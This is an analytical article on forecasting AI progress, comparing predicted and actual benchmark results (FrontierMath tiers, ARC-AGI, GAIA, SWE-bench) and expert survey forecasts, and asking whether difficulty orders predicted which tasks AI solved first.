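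The effect may be temporary. The same post argues that the recent faster growth in time horizons will probably slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget and developers can no longer cheaply multiply the compute it uses. The advantage of mathematics and code may also shrink as reinforcement learning is applied more widely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year* reports rapid gains in visual understanding and common sense as well as in mathematics and programming. But benchmarks for those skills usually have answer keys, so the gains are weak evidence of progress on work that is hard to check.

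When several companies' models do better than forecast on the same kinds of task within a few months, the cause is more likely a new method they share than one company's priorities. A forecaster should then re-estimate the difficulties using only models that use the new method, because the order based on older models' results no longer applies.

### The effect of calling a benchmark hard

Publishing a difficulty order can also change it. When designers present a benchmark as hard, developers can use it to show publicly that their models are better, so they collect similar problems, build verifiers and adjust their training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at 2,340 metres, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. Competition among AI developers spreads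 benchmark preparation in the same way. Ho and colleagues observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

When publicity speeds up progress on a benchmark, a forecast that ignores it predicts too late a date. Suppose scores on a new benchmark follow a logistic curve, starting at 10% and rising by 1.5 log-odds units a year. They should reach 90% in 2.9 years. If publicity doubles the rate after the first year, they reach 90% in about two years. Scores on an equally hard benchmark that attracts no attention still take 2.9 years, so two benchmarks with the same place in the order are solved almost a year apart.

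Calling a task impossible may move it later in the order. Narayanan observes that AI researchers seldom try to solve NP-complete problems exactly and instead work on easier, approximate versions. A task at the very end of an order may therefore stay there partly because nobody is working on it.

A forecast based on a benchmark, however, will be too early for the work that the benchmark represents. CORE-Bench uses only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes, and it requires only particular results. Its creators now treat it as solved, but they warn that reproducing a whole paper may be harder. They had also prepared a second set of papers to use once an agent passed 80%. Comparing scores on a famous benchmark with scores on a fresh set like this is the most direct way to detect the feedback. If models have improved much faster on the famous set, developers have probably been training for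 it.

The feedback also biases the historical record. The hard benchmarks solved in the past are mostly ones that developers wanted to beat and could check automatically. If a forecaster uses the average time it took to solve them to predict progress on a new task without a popular benchmark, the estimate will probably be too short.

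## Turning a difficulty order into dates

A difficulty order predicts which tasks machines will solve first, but not when. To add dates, a forecaster also needs to know how fast AI is improving. One method is to extend the past trend in AI capability until it reaches each benchmark's difficulty. Another is to ask experts when they expect each task on a list to be solved.

The resulting dates can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged the speed of progress or the order in which machines would solve the tasks. Suppose a forecaster expects machines to solve three tasks in 2, 4 and 8 years. If the tasks take 1, 2 and 4 years, the order was right and progress was twice as fast as expected. If they take 4, 2 and 8 years, the first two were in the wrong order, and no adjustment for speed would have corrected the forecast. Errors of speed are easier to fix because the first few results are often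 enough to estimate the single factor by which all the predicted times are off.

### Extrapolating a capability trend

Ho and colleagues, who place AI models and benchmarks on one scale, found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If a benchmark's difficulty is 1.1 units above the capability of today's best model, the wait for a score of 50% is therefore 1.1/0.55, or 2.0 years, with a range of 1.6 to 2.4. For any score s, the formula is

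years = (D − C + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α) / g

where D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope, C is the capability of the best model and g is the growth in capability per year. With a slope of 2, going from 50% to 90% takes another 1.1 units, so models would reach 90% after 4.0 years. The table shows how the dates change if one of the inputs is wrong.

| Assumption | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
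|---|---|---|
| Gap of 1.1 units, slope of 2, growth of 0.55 a year | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gap of only 0.8 units | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Slope of 4, with the best model's score unchanged | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Growth of 0.352 a year | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Growth of 0.689 a year | 1.6 | 3.2 |

A wrong growth rate makes the predicted wait for every benchmark too long or too short by the same factor. A wrong difficulty or slope affects only one benchmark and can also change its place in the order. New benchmarks are especially prone to this because their estimated difficulties are probably too high. In the example, the best model scores about 10%. If the slope is really 4, the benchmark is only 0.55 units above the model, and both waits are half as long.

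The two other growth rates in the table come from a search for an acceleration. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to change speed once, the best fit was 0.352 units a year until about April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. Both rates are outside the interval of 0.45 to 0.67, which covers only the uncertainty about a single steady trend, so a forecast based on that interval will seem more precise than it is. The acceleration is uncertain. The ratio of the two rates, 1.95, was just below the researchers' threshold of 2, and in simulations with no acceleration their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. But METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024.

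Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast that extended a straight line through the best models up to September 2024, and it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date to make the test hard, since the first reasoning models were about to appear and every model that later extended the frontier was a reasoning model. The small error is encouraging, but the test covers only overall capability, not the dates when models solved particular benchmarks.

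Results from 2026 allow another rough check. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a capability of 2.65. At 0.55 units a year, the best models should have reached about 3.34 by November 2026. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into METR's time horizon gives 38 hours, or 24 to 66 hours across the growth rate's 95% interval. METR's update that month found that the best models could finish tasks about a working week long. The close match is partly luck, because METR had changed its tasks and the formula was extrapolating far beyond the horizons in the original data.

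Dates are least reliable for benchmarks on which every model still scores near zero. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Owen, which found performance especially hard to forecast before scores reach the steep part of the curve. With a slope of 2 and growth of 0.55 units a year, a score of 1% would take 4.2 years to rise to 50%, while a score of 3% would take 3.2 years. On a test of 100 questions, two more correct answers therefore bring the predicted date forward by a year if the score is 1%, but by only about a month if it is 40%.

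### Forecasts one year ahead

Over a single year, forecasters have predicted benchmark scores fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI, who predicted the best results at the end of 2025. The table compares their median forecasts with the results on four benchmarks, including OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024.

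| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast for a fifth benchmark, METR's RE-Bench, was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, on a scale where 1 is the performance of human experts. The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Some forecasters had not extrapolated its past scores, and some expected companies to avoid publishing evidence that their models were good at hacking.

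These forecasts were better on speed than on order. The predicted ranking of the four benchmarks was the same as their ranking at the start, so assuming no change in order would have done equally well. Only Cybench and SWE-bench Verified actually changed places.

The FrontierMath forecast also depended on when people answered. The best score was 2% until o3 reached 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that, before o3's result was announced, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%. People made the accurate forecast of 40% after scores had begun to climb, as Owen's finding would suggest.

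### The 2016 survey

For tasks with no scores to extrapolate, forecasters often rely on expert opinion. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers when 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, would become feasible. Each respondent got four tasks at random. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. Half of the survey asked how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half asked for the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

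Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that machines had publicly reached 10 of these 32 milestones after about six years. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A single forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25.

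The experts scored 0.19. Multiplying or dividing all their waiting times by 1.5, which changes the predicted speed of progress but not the order of the milestones, worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. To test the order, Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts to different milestones, which worsened the score to 0.31.

That last comparison makes the experts' order look better than it was, because Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once. He had rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey, or up to 10% if it was lower, so 24 milestones had a forecast of 10%, seven had 50% and one had 90%. The average Brier score over all possible shuffles of these forecasts is 0.27. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance, which matches the nine that the experts expected, would have scored 0.22. The experts' order still contained some information, because only about 3% of shuffles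 would do as well. But the 3% figure overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the milestones as independent, and a single advance in language models brought several of them at once.

Levermore also found that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts expected, while games and robotics had progressed more slowly.

### How the wording changes the dates

Respondents predicted later dates when the survey gave them a number of years and asked for a probability than when it gave them a probability and asked for a number of years. The median answer for how long until there was an even chance that AI could compose a top-40 song was 10 years, but the median answer for the chance of this within 10 years was 27.5%.

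The wording of the question can also change the order. By the median dates, AI would write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. But respondents who were asked for the chance of each within ten years gave medians of 1% for the novel and 5% for the theorems, which puts the theorems slightly ahead.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task in 40 years, but to be able to take over every occupation only in 90. The two should happen at about the same time, since jobs consist of tasks. AI Impacts therefore warns against comparing the date for mathematical research, which the survey presented as a task, with the date for "AI researcher", presented as an occupation. A forecaster who mixes the two kinds of question may mistake an effect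 of wording for a difference in difficulty.

The survey also couldn't rank 15 of the 32 milestones against each other, because their median dates were all exactly ten years away, probably because people like round numbers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that turning individual answers into one published date also requires judgement, both in fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves.

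### The same survey after ten years

The ten-year period in the survey's questions ended in 2026. The table compares the forecasts for twelve milestones with what happened. The median dates and the ten-year chances come from different respondents, and the outcomes are approximate. For example, Facebook's Pluribus beat poker professionals in 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set in 2020.

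| Milestone | Median date | Chance within ten years | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 70% | 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players, using video of the screen | 2021 | 70% | No known case |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 55% | Not yet |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2023 | 25% | 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 50% | 2023 |
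| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | 2020 |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2026 | 50% | 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 65% | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 50% | 2025 |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions | 2026 | 57.5% | Not yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 5% | By 2026 |
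| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 5% | 2026 |

The ten-year chances sum to an expected 5.5 milestones, but machines reached nine. The Brier score is 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time. The two mathematical milestones account for much of the error, but the other ten still score 0.29. Some outcomes are debatable. The theorem milestone includes choosing which theorems to prove, and StarCraft may have been feasible for a lab that spent a year on it.

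The experts' median dates also predicted the order badly. Leaving out ties, the twelve milestones make 51 pairs, and the experts had 27 in the right order and 24 in the wrong one, a Kendall correlation of about 0.06. Laundry, LEGO and StarCraft account for 18 of the 24 reversed pairs, which matches the pattern Levermore found. The twelve milestones are not a random sample, so another selection could give a higher or lower correlation.

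A single correction for speed would not have improved the forecasts much. The theorem task took about a fifth of the median predicted time, while the laundry task has already taken almost twice as long as predicted. Shortening all the predicted times would have improved the theorem forecast but worsened the laundry forecast.

### Later surveys

Later surveys asked about many of the same milestones. The first, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), recontacted people in late 2019 who had answered the 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two more, one of 738 researchers in 2022 and one of 2,778 in October 2023.

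The 2022 answers cast doubt on how well AI researchers know the state of their own field. That summer, they estimated that AI was about five years from reaching several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that machines had already reached. Grace and colleagues had kept all the old tasks on the list, whether or not they thought AI could already do them. Of 18 tasks that they compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the new surveys and three had earlier ones. A later date is reasonable for a task that AI has been slow to master, but not for one it can already do. The method makes this problem worse, because the curves fitted to the answers allow only dates after the survey. The 2016 forecasts' good score after six years may therefore be partly due to luck.

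Between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became widely known, experts' predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks, and by an average of one year across all 32. The experts still expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it produced publishable theorems or solved a long-standing mathematical problem. AI was solving such problems by 2026, so the 20-year gap did not occur, regardless of whether one thinks AI has written such a novel.

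### Recent errors of speed

Most forecasts since then have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

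In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Both steps took about a quarter of the time he had allowed, or less, so speeding up the whole forecast by a single factor would have corrected most of it. The June 2026 revision of the benchmark, which fixed many faulty problems, may account for part of the rise. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year earlier.

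Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread low scores. On a curve like the one Ho and colleagues use, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who counts percentage points will therefore think progress on a hard benchmark has barely begun.

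Some forecasts were out of date within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median predictions for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

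Forecasters can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that their scenario's numerical measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. With data up to July 2026, the estimate rose to about 75%. At that pace, the progress the scenario expects in a year would take about 16 months.

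Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again revises their estimates of speed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. A tenfold increase in the horizon takes about 18 months with the old estimate and about 13 with Kokotajlo's new one. The change moves the predicted dates for all longer tasks earlier but leaves their order the same.

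Mathematics was a larger surprise. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. He reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, though formal validation could take several years. He also says AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The wait therefore seems to have been less than two years instead of about thirty, a far larger error than on FrontierMath. Rapid progress in AI generally was only part of the surprise. Todd had also expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas, and had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert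 gave a 60% chance by 2040, but that question also counted problems that AI substantially helped to solve.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

When AI can't do a task at all, forecasters have no trend to extend. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that they should then reason from first principles, asking how much computation the human brain uses for the task, how much training data exists and how easily developers can tell good attempts from bad ones. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable once AI has some minimal competence.

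His main evidence is that people who extrapolate tend to imagine better versions of current systems. In 2013, the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules, which machine learning soon disproved. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do in a table that didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation. The FrontierMath forecasts made before o3 and the 2016 dates for mathematics fit this argument, since in both cases forecasters underestimated skills that AI had barely begun to show.

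To estimate when human-level AI will arrive, Erdil starts from his argument that developers mainly lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He estimates that evolution needed at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and that AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. He assumes that the number they will need is equally likely to be at any power of ten up to that limit. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 powers of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true chance is significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

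The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If that limit were 10³⁵ operations, the same calculation would give 60% before halving. No experiment has measured how much computation the search needs, and forecasters can't correct the estimate from early results as they could with a benchmark trend. The calculation also gives a date only for human-level AI as a whole, not for separate tasks. Similar reasoning about the brain's computing power led Moravec to suggest that robots might do almost any simple chore by 2010.

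Erdil's examples are also weaker evidence against forecasts based on a capability trend than against the forecasts he criticises. He objects to assuming that scores rise in a straight line, or that future systems will have the same skills as present ones. Ho and colleagues' method assumes neither, and it can predict a date for a benchmark on which models score 5% today. It fails when every score is zero, because the gap between the models' capability and the benchmark's difficulty could then be almost any size.

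First-principles reasoning may be more useful for predicting the order in which tasks are solved than for predicting the dates. Erdil's order, in which AI systems master scientific reasoning before perception and movement, has done well so far. An influential study of jobs, by contrast, had treated scientific skills as a sign that a task would resist automation by language models. A forecaster can use first-principles reasoning to sort unsolved tasks into broad groups, give each group a wide range of dates, and start extrapolating once the first systems score clearly above zero.

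## How benchmarks with difficulty levels have fared

Some designers sort a benchmark's tasks into difficulty levels before any AI system does well on them. In effect, they forecast that systems will solve the lower levels first, and later scores show whether they were right. A level can be harder on average than the one below it even if many of its tasks belong in other levels, so the order of the levels and the placement of individual tasks need separate checks.

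### MATH, GAIA and SWE-bench Verified

MATH, released in 2021, contains 12,500 competition problems on five levels. The levels come from Art of Problem Solving, a website for people who enter such competitions, so they reflect difficulty for people. GPT-2 solved about 15% of the problems on level 1 and 4% on level 5. In 2023, GPT-4, prompted with an elaborate method called cumulative reasoning, solved 58% of a sample of 500 problems. It solved 32% of the 134 problems on level 5, which implies about 67% on the other four levels together. Little more than a year later, in September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% on the same sample. Even if all 26 of its failures were on level 5, it solved 81% of that level.

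GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, sorts its 466 questions into three levels by the steps and tools a person needed to answer them. Level 1 questions usually take at most five steps and one tool, level 2 questions take about five to ten steps and several tools, and level 3 questions can take any number of either. The table shows results from the original paper, OpenAI and a leaderboard at Princeton University.

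| Who answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4 with plugins, November 2023 | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, February 2025 | 74% | 69% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 82% | 73% | 65% |

The levels were in the expected order each time, although the scaffolds differed and some results cover only part of the questions. By February 2025, scores on levels 1 and 2 were well above 50% and only 5 points apart. The level 3 score passed 50% within the next seven months. People found all three levels almost equally easy, so their success rates would have been a poor indicator of how far apart the levels were for GPT-4. The average times people took, about 7, 11 and 18 minutes, were a better indicator.

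SWE-bench Verified groups its 500 software repairs by how long annotators estimated each would take. The estimate is less than 15 minutes for 194 repairs, 15 minutes to an hour for 261, one to four hours for 42, and more than four hours for three. Anthropic's safety reports give separate results for the repairs estimated at an hour or more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 23% of these in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 47% that November. Their overall scores were 62% and 81%, which implies that they solved roughly 66% and 84% of the shorter repairs. The success rate on shorter repairs had therefore passed 50% by February, while the rate on longer ones was still below 50% nine months later. Some of that delay may be due to the faulty tests that OpenAI later found.

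### FrontierMath's four tiers

FrontierMath had three tiers when Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says they range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student. The leading models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve Tier 3 for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

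Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, after reasoning models began to make the first three tiers too easy. Most of its 50 problems came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on a short research project and condensed the result into a question whose answer a program can check. At launch, models had solved only three of the problems across all attempts, using assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

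| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (Tiers 1–3), GPT-5 Pro (Tier 4) | 29% | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026, revised problems | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |

Tier 4 was harder than Tiers 1–3 at first. Models reached 38% on Tiers 1–3 in November 2025 and on Tier 4 about four months later. By June 2026, the best model's scores on the two sets were one point apart. Tier 4 then had only 41 private problems, so the model's score on it had a standard error of about 5 points, and the one-point difference is too small to show which set was harder for it.

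The first row understates the gap because GPT-5 Pro is a stronger model than GPT-5. Test conditions also changed. Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because more and more models were reaching it, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which gives the scores for Gemini 3 Pro.

FrontierMath results give no sign that OpenAI's models trained on the Tier 4 problems the company can see. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the tier's 48 original private problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthropic's models also caught up quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's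 toughest problems*.

Within Tiers 1–3, the size of the gap depended on how testers ran the model. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini with a Python tool solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt, including over 28% of Tier 3. Epoch AI measured only 11% for the same model, and found in a related test that o3-mini solved far more problems in Tier 1 than in Tiers 2 and 3. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, explained that the high-scoring run used much more computation, which let the model catch and correct many of its errors.

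The post, by a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, gives another reason the tiers were so close. Every FrontierMath answer must be a number or another short expression so that a program can check it. The author had helped choose problems for contests with the same restriction and found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. Some advanced problems may therefore require specialist knowledge and a long calculation but no new idea. This would also explain why o3-mini solved nearly a third of FrontierMath but failed proof problems from a Hungarian contest that some ninth-graders solved.

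### The June 2026 revision

FrontierMath scores from before and after June 2026 are for different sets of problems. After OpenAI noticed more errors than expected, Epoch AI began an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians reviewed them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the results. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. It corrected 12 of the 50 in Tier 4 and removed 7, which left 338 problems across all tiers.

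Errors were about equally common in both parts, at 43% and 38%, but Epoch AI removed a much larger share of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier. Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 by answering 36 of the remaining 41 problems correctly. If the seven removed problems had stayed in and no model could match their answer keys, it would have scored 75% with the same 36 correct answers.

Faulty problems probably also made FrontierMath look harder than it was. If models could never match the answer key on a faulty problem, the highest possible scores on the original version were about 57% for Tiers 1–3 and 62% for Tier 4. The true limits were higher, because an error does not always change the expected answer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the revised version were higher across the board, while the ranking of models was similar. The revision therefore matters a great deal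 for dating when a tier was solved, though it has little effect on comparisons between models.

It also changes the meaning of an earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) found that models had solved 165 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, at least once. Because the gains from repeated attempts were slowing, Epoch AI guessed that even unlimited attempts would not take the models of the time past 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were out of reach. It had also given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none. Wrong answer keys would have produced the same result, so some of the problems may have seemed hard only because they contained errors.

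### Predicting single problems

A problem's level is a much weaker guide than the averages suggest. Suppose someone draws one problem at random from Tiers 1–3 and one from Tier 4, and a model solves exactly one of them. With Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 38% and 19%, the chance that it solved the one from the lower tiers is

(0.38 × 0.81) / (0.38 × 0.81 + 0.62 × 0.19)

or 72%. With GPT-5.4 Pro's scores the chance is 62%, and with Fable 5's it is 48%, no better than tossing a coin. The levels of MATH did somewhat better in 2023. By the same calculation, if GPT-4 solved just one of two problems, one from level 5 and one from a lower level, it was the lower-level problem 81% of the time.

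Different models tended to solve the same FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI divided its runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved in at least two groups. GPT-5 solved 134 problems over 32 runs, and only one of them was new. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 of the 25 problems that only one group had solved, which Epoch AI attributes to its being the only one with a web search tool. The problems that other models have already solved are therefore likely to predict a new model's successes better than the tiers do.

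Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs in October 2025. The runs solved eight different problems in total, four of them both times. One of those four had not been solved by any other model. Solving it twice suggests a real difference in skill, whereas the four problems solved only once could easily be luck.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved another problem that no model had solved before. It seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The author had judged the problem's difficulty by a harder route than the one the model took. In ten further runs, the ordinary GPT-5.4 solved one more new problem, which brought the number ever solved to 20 of 48.

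Luck and small changes in settings also affect results. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected the wording of one Tier 4 problem and gave it again to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" reasoning setting solved it, while GPT-5.2 failed at the next higher setting.

GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem in September 2026, 14 months after the tier came out. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, told followers that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own, 量子位 reports. In the test that OpenAI published, Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of 41. AI systems had solved every problem by then, so at least one system must have solved the problem Astra missed. Even the strongest model therefore did not solve the problems in a strict order.

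### The ARC-AGI series

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, mainly replaces the whole test rather than grading the puzzles within it by difficulty. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of coloured grids in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the designers avoided puzzles that a program can solve by trying many rules, and added puzzles in which several rules interact. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions an AI system needs with the number people need.

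| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 53% | 3% at most | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5% | 54.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The scores for o3 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), and those for the last two models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Models passed 50% on the three versions of ARC-AGI in the order the versions were released. An unreleased version of o3 passed 50% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, GPT-5.2 Pro did so on ARC-AGI-2 a year later, and Astra did so on ARC-AGI-3 nine months after that. Reaching 50% took about five years from release on ARC-AGI-1, nine months on ARC-AGI-2 and six months on ARC-AGI-3.

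The designers partly guaranteed this success by making each version hard for systems that did well on the last one. A new version was therefore bound to be harder for the models available at its release, and their real prediction was that it would stay harder for later models. Every model in the table did score lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, though the gap shrank from about 50 points to less than 4.

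ARC-AGI-3 is either clearly the hardest of the three ARC-AGI tests for GPT-6 Astra or the easiest, depending on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. On the same games, it scored 99.9% with a scaffold that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next, which is higher than its score on either older test. The second run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

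### Ranking whole benchmarks a year apart

The scores of separate benchmarks also imply a difficulty order, but that order may not last. At the end of 2025, the benchmark with the lowest scores was the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and game development. People judged whether the results were at least as good as a professional's, and the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

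The table compares it with six other benchmarks that were unsaturated at the end of 2025. Four of the earlier scores come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 that December. Four of the 2026 scores come from OpenAI's page on Astra, which also lists rival models, and the 2026 score for SWE-bench Pro comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. The numbers in brackets are ranks, with 1 for the highest score.

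| Benchmark | Best score, late 2025 | Best score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 77.9% (1) | 91.5% (4) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 55.6% (2) | 80.3% (5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% (3) | 95.0% (2) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.0% (4) | 65.0% (6) |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 40.7% (5) | 94% (3) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% (6) | 97.6% (1) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (7) | 41.3% (7) |

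Of the 21 pairs of benchmarks, 11 kept their order and 10 reversed it. Kendall's rank correlation is therefore (11 − 10)/21, or about 0.05, and Spearman's is 0.07. The ranking at the end of 2025 barely predicted the ranking in 2026, except that the Remote Labor Index was last in both.

Eight of the ten reversals involve one of the two parts of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Among the other five benchmarks, the Kendall correlation is 0.6. FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from sixth place to first. A program can check every FrontierMath answer, which fits the argument that automatic checking moves tasks earlier in the order, but a program can also check SWE-bench Pro and most of Humanity's Last Exam.

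The Remote Labor Index kept its place in the difficulty ordering even though scores on it rose very fast. They rose by 3.3 units on the log-odds scale, which allows for the flat parts of a logistic curve. Only Tier 4 gained more (5.2), and Humanity's Last Exam gained 0.6. Progress on the index's freelance projects varied widely among models. Astra, which had nearly perfect scores on Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, completed only about 21% of them.

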